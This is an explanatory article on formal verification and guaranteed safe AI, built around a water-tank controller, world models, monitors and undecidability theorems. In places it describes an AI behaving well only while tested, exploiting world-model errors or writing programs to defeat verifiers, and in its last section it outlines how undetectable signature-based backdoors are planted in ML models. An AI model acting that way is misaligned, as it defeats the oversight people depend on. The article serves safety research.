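# Provably Safe AI: Verifying Successor Systems and Proving Limits on Capability

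## What it means to prove that an AI system is safe

Researchers working on provably safe AI want to build AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that they keep to stated safety constraints. A simple program should be able to check the proof. This approach belongs to formal verification, a branch of computer science more than sixty years old, in which engineers prove that a program or chip meets a precise description of what it must do. For example, engineers proved the logic of the software for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro before anyone wrote the code. According to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for artificial organs, the developers report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. That is a long record, although the developers are reporting on their own software and part of the paper's team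 works for a verification company.

The case for applying the method to AI rests on the fact that a proof's validity does not depend on who found it or how intelligent the system it describes is. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes little computation. How much safety a proof provides then depends on exactly what it covers.

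### A proof about a water tank

Take a tank whose water level, x, changes once per step. A pump adds an inflow u of anywhere from 0 to 5 units, and the town draws off a demand d of anywhere from 0 to 3. The next level is

x′ = x + u − d

The tank overflows above 100, and the operators want at least 7 units in reserve. These limits give a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, x must stay between 7 and 100 at every step. The controller, the program that sets the pump, sets u to 0 when x is above 95 and to 5 when x is below 10. This rule does not restrict u when x is from 10 to 95.

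Suppose the level now lies somewhere from 7 to 100. There are three cases.

- **Above 95.** The pump is off, so the level cannot rise, and it falls by at most 3. The next level is above 92 and no higher than 100.
- **Below 10.** Five units come in and at most 3 go out, so the level rises by between 2 and 5. The next level is at least 9 and below 15.
- **From 10 to 95.** The lowest possible result is 10 + 0 − 3 = 7. The highest is 95 + 5 − 0 = 100.

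Every level in the range leads to another level in the range at the next step, so a tank that starts in the range stays in it for as long as the tank runs. A property that holds at every moment of a system's operation is called an invariant. Control engineers have long defined safety this way, as staying inside a safe set of states, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop.

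A slightly stronger requirement, that the level never drop below 8, cannot be proved, because the tank goes from level 10 to 7 when the pump is off and demand is 3. Malhotra and colleagues regard such counterexamples as the real value of the method, since they give engineers the exact inputs that cause the failure.

A verifier is a program or procedure that establishes whether a system meets its specification. It is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every system that meets it. Checking one step at a time, as above, is sound but incomplete. Suppose the specification required only that the level never equal 6. Any tank that starts between 7 and 100 meets it. But the one-step check has to cover every level other than 6, including 4, and a full pump and a demand of 3 take the level from 4 to 6, so the check fails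 even though the system meets the specification. The remedy is to prove the stronger claim first, that the level stays between 7 and 100. Finding a strong enough claim whose truth at one step guarantees its truth at the next can be the hard part of a verification.

The tank example does not yet involve AI, but its proof holds however the controller picks the inflow when the level is between 10 and 95. A learned system could therefore pick it, perhaps to run the pump when electricity is cheap. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts those weights when the network makes mistakes, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The hand-written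 controller has a line that stops the pump above 95, but a network that has learned to do the same may do it only through the joint effect of all its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can compute what the network does at one level, but establishing what it does at every level is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". The tank's proof avoids this problem by fixing the rule at both ends and allowing for every possible choice in between.

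### What the proof rests on

A proof about real software can be far too long for anyone to read carefully, so engineers write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle. A small core of the assistant, called the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. Faults in the rest of the assistant, including any automation that suggests steps, do no harm because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, whatever its source, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. A proof in this form is a certificate, an object that a simple program can check and that implies the property in question.

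The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold. For the tank, the trusted base also includes a sensor that reads the true level and a pump that stops on command. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs about seL4, a verified core for operating systems. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no other device in the machine overwrites the system's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. According to the developers, the assumptions are "much more likely to cause problems" than the proof checking.

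The wording of the theorem is also part of the trusted base. Suppose someone entering the tank's assumptions reverses two inequality signs, so that demand must be at least 3 and at most 0. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, including that the level never passes 1, and the kernel accepts the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for cryptographic proof systems, warns of theorems like this, which pass the kernel "while establishing nothing". People have to find them. A proof settles only what the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls verification ("did I build the system right?"), not validation ("did I build the right system?").

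If a water main bursts and demand jumps to 9, a tank at level 10 with the pump off drops to 1. The controller then turns the pump fully on, but with 5 units flowing in and 9 flowing out, the tank runs dry. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this tank, because it showed only that the level stays between 7 and 100 *if* demand stays between 0 and 3. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". The same essay raises the possibility that a system with a motive to break its constraints would seek out states that the model describes wrongly and exploit them. For example, a tank controller that also set the price of water could push demand past 3 by making water nearly free.

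### Proof and testing

People usually gain confidence in a controller by running it and watching what it does. Suppose a programmer types 96 instead of 95 in the rule. The tank now overflows only if the level is between 95 and 96 and, in the same step, the pump runs at almost full speed while almost nobody draws water. A thousand trial runs could miss that, especially if the controller seldom pumps hard when the tank is nearly full. An attempted proof fails immediately, because 96 + 5 is 101, which is more than the tank can hold.

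If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them can prove that it has no bugs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, therefore slightly overstated the point when he wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. If the tank's level, inflow and demand are whole numbers, its rule permits 2,096 combinations, and a laptop could test them all, but nobody can test every message a person might type to a chatbot.

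Tests can also support statistical claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and so probably fails less than once per million miles. At the customary 95 per cent confidence, the bound is nearer three failures per million miles. The inference assumes that later traffic resembles the test traffic, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Testing therefore rests on assumptions too, and testers can leave them unstated, whereas a formal proof must include them. Unlike a car, an AI system that can recognise a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Tests can miss problems even without such behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within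 a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

### A safe controller, a safe replacement, a limited pump

"Provably safe AI" can mean quite different things, and the tank example helps distinguish them. The three cases above prove that *a controller* is safe for one rule, one pump, and one range of demand.

Any replacement for the controller must also be proved safe, whether somebody installs a new one a year later or the old one rewrites its own code. If the new program still turns the pump off above 95 and fully on below 10, the same three cases apply and nobody needs to inspect the rest of it. If it raises the upper threshold to 97 to store more water, the tank can reach 102. Somebody therefore has to prove that each successor, meaning a later system that an existing AI builds or turns into, is safe before it takes over. If the existing AI approves its own successors, the proof has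 to cover how it judges programs that do not exist yet.

The pump cannot deliver more than 5 units per step, whatever program runs it. This is a capability limitation, a bound on what a system is able to do, as distinct from what it is inclined to do. It guarantees, without any knowledge of the controller, that the level rises by at most 5n after n steps. A tank at 50 therefore cannot overflow within ten steps, even if the software is broken or hostile. It can overflow on the eleventh, so this guarantee is much weaker than the controller's own proof. The limit also means that with a demand of 9, even a perfect controller cannot keep the tank from running dry. But the bound survives every change of software and fails only if someone fits a bigger pump. The controller's proof depends on it too, because with a pump of 8 the third case would give 95 + 8 = 103, and the tank would overflow.

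### From 2013 to the present

In 2013 the computer scientist Omohundro proposed "provably safe but limited autonomous systems". These would, among other things, run only on specified hardware and shut down reliably, and they would help build less limited successors. Around the same time, researchers studying self-modifying agents were asking how a system could prove anything about a later version of itself. In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. In 2024 Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and fourteen others brought several such proposals together under the name "guaranteed safe AI". That year the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also began *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that runs to the end of 2027.

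None of this work has produced a strong formal assurance about the overall behaviour of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes formal verification as offering a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, repeats that judgement almost word for word. Testing does not provide this assurance either. According to the same document, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and one competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

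Progress may be slow because a general-purpose assistant is much harder to verify than the tank. The tank's specification is a pair of numbers, and one line of arithmetic describes its surroundings. For the assistant, nobody has written down in mathematics what counts as harm, or how a paragraph of advice affects the person who reads it, and the system to be verified is a network with billions of weights. The ordinary software around the model is easier to verify. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs could secure a large share of the vulnerable components on which AI systems run, though they are not expected to remove all risk. It also says that AI coding agents may do much of the labour that has so far made such proofs too expensive.

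## The three parts of a safety guarantee

The proof about the tank combined a limit on the water level, an equation for how the level changes, and an argument by cases. Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI by the same three parts, which they call a specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification in that model.

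### What goes in and what comes out

In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each action it might take next. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the tank never overflows. The verifier computes that number, or a range that contains it. The system is guaranteed safe if the result is one people have agreed to accept.

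The world model returns a set of distributions because not every uncertainty comes with a probability. An engineer may have good statistics on how often a pump fails, but nobody gave a probability for the demand on the tank, so the proof allowed for anything from 0 to 3. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the engineer can say only that the pump sticks open on a given day with a probability between 1 and 3 in 10,000, and that a stuck pump always floods the tank. The verifier can then return a probability of 0.9997 to 0.9999 for a day without a flood. A town would accept this controller if it required a probability of at least 0.9995, but not if it required 0.9998.

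Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that the controller never orders more than 5 units. Whether the tank overflows also depends on how the water behaves. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. They do not require anyone to understand how the AI works internally.

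Some tasks need much more modelling than others. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification is that the new program does what the old one did and has none of the listed kinds of security holes. The world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The same paper also describes a hypothetical AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, which would need a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

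### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

The scale for world models runs from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no world model, so the assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the program. At level 1, developers train a black-box simulator, which predicts what will happen but can't be inspected. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causes and effects in the model. At level 4, the model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world, as "the controller never orders more than 5 units" does. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its customers.

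Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. The tank's limits are at level 3, where people write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are easy to express. A level 4 specification is a logical formula that uses neural networks to connect some of its terms to real things. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is a level 4 specification if a network decides what counts as a pedestrian. A proof that the car follows this rule would not protect someone whom the network failed to recognise. Level 7 would capture everything that people might want in every context.

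Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much it has covered so far. A level 8 verifier has a formula for this. For example, a program that tries the tank's 2,096 combinations at random will eventually reach all of them, which puts it at level 6. If it also keeps count and reports that 596 remain, it is at level 8. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof makes that bound zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and follow.

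According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. It treats level 9 as enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. Including level 8 seems lenient, since the 596 unchecked combinations may include the one that floods the tank, and an adversary would search them for it.

A weak part also limits what the strong parts can guarantee. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator guarantees only that nothing goes wrong in the simulator.

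### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for an imperfect world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and somebody has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model. The real system meets it whenever the model is right at every step, which has a probability of at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of error at each step, is one in a million, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 99 per cent over 10,000 steps, 90 per cent over 100,000 and 37 per cent over a million. A controller that acts once a minute takes a million steps in just under two years. To keep the probability at 99 per cent for that long, e would have to be about one in 100 million.

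The formula is a lower bound, since some errors are harmless. But it holds only if e is the chance of an error at a step *given that the model has made no errors before it*. If the model is certain to make exactly one error in the million steps, and the error is equally likely to come at any step, the chance of an error at each step is still one in a million, but the chance of finishing without an error is zero.

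A fixed e is also hard to justify when an AI uses the model to choose its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the tank's model is right about 9,999 of 10,000 pumping schedules, and wrongly predicts that the remaining one is safe and very cheap. A planner that searches for the cheapest safe schedule will choose that one every time. The model's error rate on the chosen schedules is then 100 per cent, although its average across all schedules is 0.01 per cent.

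A common remedy is to verify the system for a short period and then verify it again. Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, describes a version of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler, trusted controller could still return the system to safety a couple of steps later. If it could not, the trusted controller takes over. This makes verification much easier, but shorter periods do not by themselves improve the model. Over a thousand periods of a thousand steps, the probabilities still multiply out to 37 per cent. That figure improves only if somebody notices between periods that the model has gone wrong.

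Both the paper and Ammann therefore call for a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a backup when they diverge. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup because it cannot safely switch off on a motorway. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who was offered co-authorship of the paper, likes the idea of monitors but objects, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that they would be pointless if there were a guarantee. His objection would apply to an unconditional guarantee, but this one holds only while the model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks.

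### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a system's safety property has no proof, it can be violated. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, so a statement with no proof is false in at least one such structure. Their argument also relies on the fact that even the largest computers have finitely many states. A powerful enough AI may well find out how to violate an unprovable safety property, and a malicious one will do so.

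For a finite machine with a complete description, the conclusion is correct and does not need Gödel's theorem. A program can list every state that the machine can reach. If the list includes an unsafe state, the route to it is a violation, and if not, the list proves that the machine is safe. But the description must be complete. If the axioms for the tank left out the size of the pump, nobody could prove that the tank never overflows, even if it never does, because the axioms would also fit a tank with a bigger pump. The argument also does not extend to programs with unlimited memory, because no general procedure can decide whether such programs ever reach an unsafe state.

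A proof may exist but be impractical to produce. The number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory, so a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good argument can be much shorter than a list of every state, as when three cases replaced the tank's 2,096 combinations, but no theorem guarantees a short argument for every safe system.

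Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, though each is quick to check. They hope that AI will split long proofs into parts. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about 2.1 million in total. Splitting helps only if somebody can find a good place to divide the problem, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

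An attack may also be possible but very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a lock opens only for a secret 256-bit key. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never open it, because the intruder might guess the key. But a machine that had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ of the possible keys. Cryptographers therefore prove that an attacker's chance of success is tiny, and a specification for an AI system could likewise require a tiny chance of failure.

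Finally, a violation in the model may never happen in the real world. The requirement that the tank never drop below 8 failed because the model allows a fall from 10 to 7. If the town never draws 3 units when the tank is low, the real level may never fall that far. A cautious model produces false alarms because it includes events that do not occur.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give an argument that does not depend on the theorem. People who trust a system without a proof must rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fabricate. This is a better reason than the theorem to insist on proofs wherever an AI might be hostile. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro later made the more cautious claim that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe". That is plausible given how often people find security holes in ordinary software, but it no longer follows from logic alone.

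### Proofs about models and facts about the world

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its proofs are about models of the world. The essayist Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes at length, argues that the proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software had no programming errors, but they proved nothing about the descent itself, or even that the computer would keep running if a transistor was defective.

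Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk argues that the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", since somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

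Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. If the model's range of possibilities includes everything that can happen, a proof about the model also holds for the real world. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Using one does not require anyone to measure the starting conditions in full, which answers another of Dickson's objections. The tank's proof, for example, works for any starting level from 7 to 100.

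Both Ammann and the 2024 paper add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. For example, the proof in *Containment Verification* (2026) covers every action an AI could send to the software around it, on the stated assumption that the modelled events match the real effects. Stating an assumption makes it easier to check but no more likely to be true, and only observation can show that a model's range includes everything that can happen.

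It is harder to tell whether a range can be both wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible" and says a working demonstration would be more convincing than further papers. The answer probably depends on the domain. Engineers can put firm limits on a pump, but this is much harder to do for people and living cells.

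### Models of people and of biology

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose listing the things a person might do, without predicting which of them the person will do, and having the verifier check every possibility.

For a self-driving car, the list could include every path a pedestrian can take at up to 8 metres per second, about the speed of a fast sprint. This requires no assumptions about how pedestrians choose to move, but a car that takes two seconds to stop must then treat everything within 16 metres of a pedestrian as possibly occupied, and on most city streets it would never set off. To get it moving, engineers have to make some such assumption, for example that pedestrians seldom jump in front of cars, and the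 guarantee then depends on it.

The approach doesn't work for chatbots, because a reader might do almost anything after reading a paragraph of advice, and hardly any useful property holds for every possible reaction. Ammann accepts this and does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots or to handle problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is solid.

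The dispute about biology mostly concerns machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds answered that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the genetic material already in the human body does.

Ammann suggests a narrower test for viruses. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a cell. A verifier could pair each protein that the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. The model would only need to cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, instead of a whole body. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a human. The test would block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the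 larger scheme built on it is too hard for now. The test would also miss a sequence that does harm without infecting anybody, such as a gene that makes bacteria produce a poison.

In the same discussion, Omohundro offers a simpler solution in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and engineers prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof involves no biology because the board has already made the biological judgement. This is much more feasible than the 2023 paper's requirement that designs be "provably safe for humans", but the guarantee is much weaker.

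### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition as a starting point. Each outcome gets a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility, roughly what one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

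Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that leaves a patient's health at 0.6, when another drug would have brought it to 0.9. If the default is 0.8, because most doctors would have achieved that, the prescription harmed the patient. If the default is 0.5, because that would be the patient's health without treatment, the prescription did not harm the patient. The definition is precise, but people who disagree about harm can have the same disagreement over which default to use.

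An easily measured substitute for harm may track harm well in ordinary circumstances but stop doing so once a system optimises for the substitute, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid defining harm by outcomes, but nobody can yet reliably tell what a network believes.

The replies mostly propose less ambitious specifications. A conservative specification forbids more than it needs to, which makes it easier to write. For the tank, "stay between 7 and 100" requires no theory of what is good for the town. A specification can also cover the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but a collision is fairly easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues also insist that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that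 a system gains nothing by going further. This rules out an instruction to store as much water as possible.

These replies work best for systems with a narrow job. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection, especially if they secure power grids, water supplies and the software that everything else runs on. Such protection may well reduce the damage a dangerous AI could do, but it would not make a general-purpose assistant provably safe.

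### Learned world models that can be checked

Few places are as simple as the tank, so safety guarantees depend heavily on whether machines can learn world models that people or programs can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for learning such models, using a delivery robot in a warehouse as an example. The robot learns a simplified model of the warehouse and an estimate of how far the model may be wrong. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has hardly any data from there and none on the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

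One existing technique, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. This guards against trusting a single wrong model. According to Delgrange, however, the technique needs a lot of data and does not scale to general settings. Current estimates of a model's error often assume that the data keep coming from the same situations, which stops being true as soon as the robot changes its behaviour.

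Alternatively, a language model can write the world model as a program. In Delgrange's proposal, the language model describes a new part of the warehouse in a formal modelling language, and a probabilistic model checker tests the description against the specification. If the check fails, the language model revises the description. The robot then tries out the resulting plan and gathers more experience. This trial is essential because the checker can find inconsistencies in the description but cannot check whether there is a forklift in the corridor.

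*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) presents OpenWorld, a system whose world models are readable programs. Researchers can check directly whether these programs are coherent, whereas the world models implicit in a generative network's predictions are often incoherent. The paper also reports that fine-tuning a language model on simulated runs through many of these worlds made it better at handling worlds it had not trained on. OpenWorld gives up "learned breadth for exactness", and can do this only where people already know the laws that govern the setting. It would suit the tank well, but not a conversation, because nobody knows the laws that govern one.

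Accurate predictions are not enough either. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned model may keep all the information needed to predict reward and still discard information that matters for safety. If a delivery takes equally long whether or not somebody is standing behind a shelf, a model can predict delivery times accurately without representing the person.

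## What no verifier can decide

Even if engineers had a perfect world model and everyone agreed on what counts as harm, a verifier would still face the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

The proof assumes that such a program, D, exists and derives a contradiction. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs for ever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of D's answer about it, so that answer is wrong and D cannot exist.

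The same limit applies to forbidden actions. Let the rule be that a tank controller never orders more than 5 units. Take any program M and any input w, and write this controller:

1. Run M on w, with no connection to the pump.
2. If M stops, order 6 units.

The controller breaks the rule exactly when M stops on w. A verifier that could decide, for every program, whether it ever breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem.

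Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof replaces "order 6 units" with "behave like a program that has the property". If a program that does nothing already has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it instead. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a verifier can always check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

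### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting argument to AI. The forbidden action is a procedure that harms humans and takes finite time. To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that the machine's programming language includes such a harmful procedure. The paper concludes that no program can solve the containment problem.

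The theorem depends on an unusual definition of containment. A machine is "containable" only if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. By this definition, someone who never switches the machine on has not contained it, though most people would say they had. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting harmful runs from harmless ones, which is a much stronger requirement than containment usually implies.

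### What the theorems of 2026 add

A verifier might do better if it had no time limit and did not always have to answer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines this case. It allows any program written in a language that can express every computation, with no limit on the program's time or memory. The requirements concern only visible behaviour, and every approval needs a certificate that a program can check in finite time.

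When a requirement forbids certain actions, anyone can confirm a violation by running the program until it happens, but no sound verifier can certify every safe program. If one did, searching for a violation and a certificate in parallel would always find one or the other, which would solve the halting problem. When a program's published output must not depend on a secret, there is no general way to confirm even violations, because a run that has published less than another so far may only be slower. Rice's theorem alone does not show whether violations, safety or both are impossible to confirm in general. A known extension, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, gives a similar pattern for the functions that programs compute, and Pérez-Acle extends it to actions and published output.

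The more novel parts concern size and time. For any sound verifier whose code is n bits long, one can write a program that searches for the verifier's certificate of the program's safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound verifier can never certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program's length is n bits plus a constant. The constant was about 940 characters for four simple verifiers that Pérez-Acle tried.

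Any question about what a program does within T steps is decidable, because a verifier can run the program for T steps and check. But a verifier that is right about every program can't be much faster than that. A program can run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so if the verifier finishes well before the limit, the program has time to make the prediction wrong. The finite memory of real computers therefore helps little, because even a small memory has a very large number of possible states.

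Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every known violation. This is reassuring about programs that arise by accident, but an AI that has read the verifier's code might write such a program deliberately.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the information in a single interaction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound proof system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain level. Otherwise, a short program could search all proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity above a million bits, then print that string. If the search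 program takes 10,000 bits, and writing down the number one million adds a few dozen, then a program of about 10,000 bits would print a string proven to need more than a million, which is a contradiction.

Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string, and assumes that for infinitely many lengths at least a fixed fraction of all strings comply with their policy. It follows that there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan's theorem says that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can prove that a string both complies and has complexity above n. But Chaitin had already shown that such a system can't prove a string has complexity above n, so the theorem adds nothing about compliance. Hasan's corollary, that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases of high complexity, does not follow, and it is false for simple policies. If the policy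 is that an order is at most 5, one comparison is enough to check each case, even when the input is a million random digits. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output. That is a good idea, but each proof would also be in some fixed system, so it would not help if the corollary were true.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to self-modification. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will keep the same status, safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that a computable rule turns each program into its next version, and that programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike. It also assumes that some safe program has an unsafe next version, and that a program that never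 gives any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

An algorithm can sometimes tell whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can, but this does not follow, and an example in the same paper contradicts it. In the example, "safe" means that the program answers every input, and each rewrite deletes all the answers but one. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

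The conclusion does hold if an idle program counts as safe and stays safe, as one would expect under a ban on forbidden actions. A program can run M on w while doing nothing visible and, if M stops, behave like a safe program whose next version is unsafe. This program is safe whether or not M stops, but its next version is unsafe exactly when M stops.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The tank is a counterexample, since its proof covers every version of a controller that keeps the two thresholds, even if the rest never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting a system to certain rewrites avoids the theorem, though it somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

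Deciding whether a rewrite is an *improvement* meets the same obstacle. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct an update that is good if a gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so no gate that always answers can accept exactly the improvements. Their main theorems come with a version for Lean. Searching is no easier: no procedure can reliably pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. (Löb's theorem, a separate obstacle, concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs.)

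Guarantees become possible again if the gate scores each update over a limited number of steps and considers a limited number of proposals, but they apply only to that score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so the halting problem does not arise for a single pass through it. Cryptography sets a different limit on verification. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the decision on any application by slightly altering a detail such as the last digits of the amount.

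One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that overrides the model's decision whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. An expert who examined the network's internals might still notice the added component.

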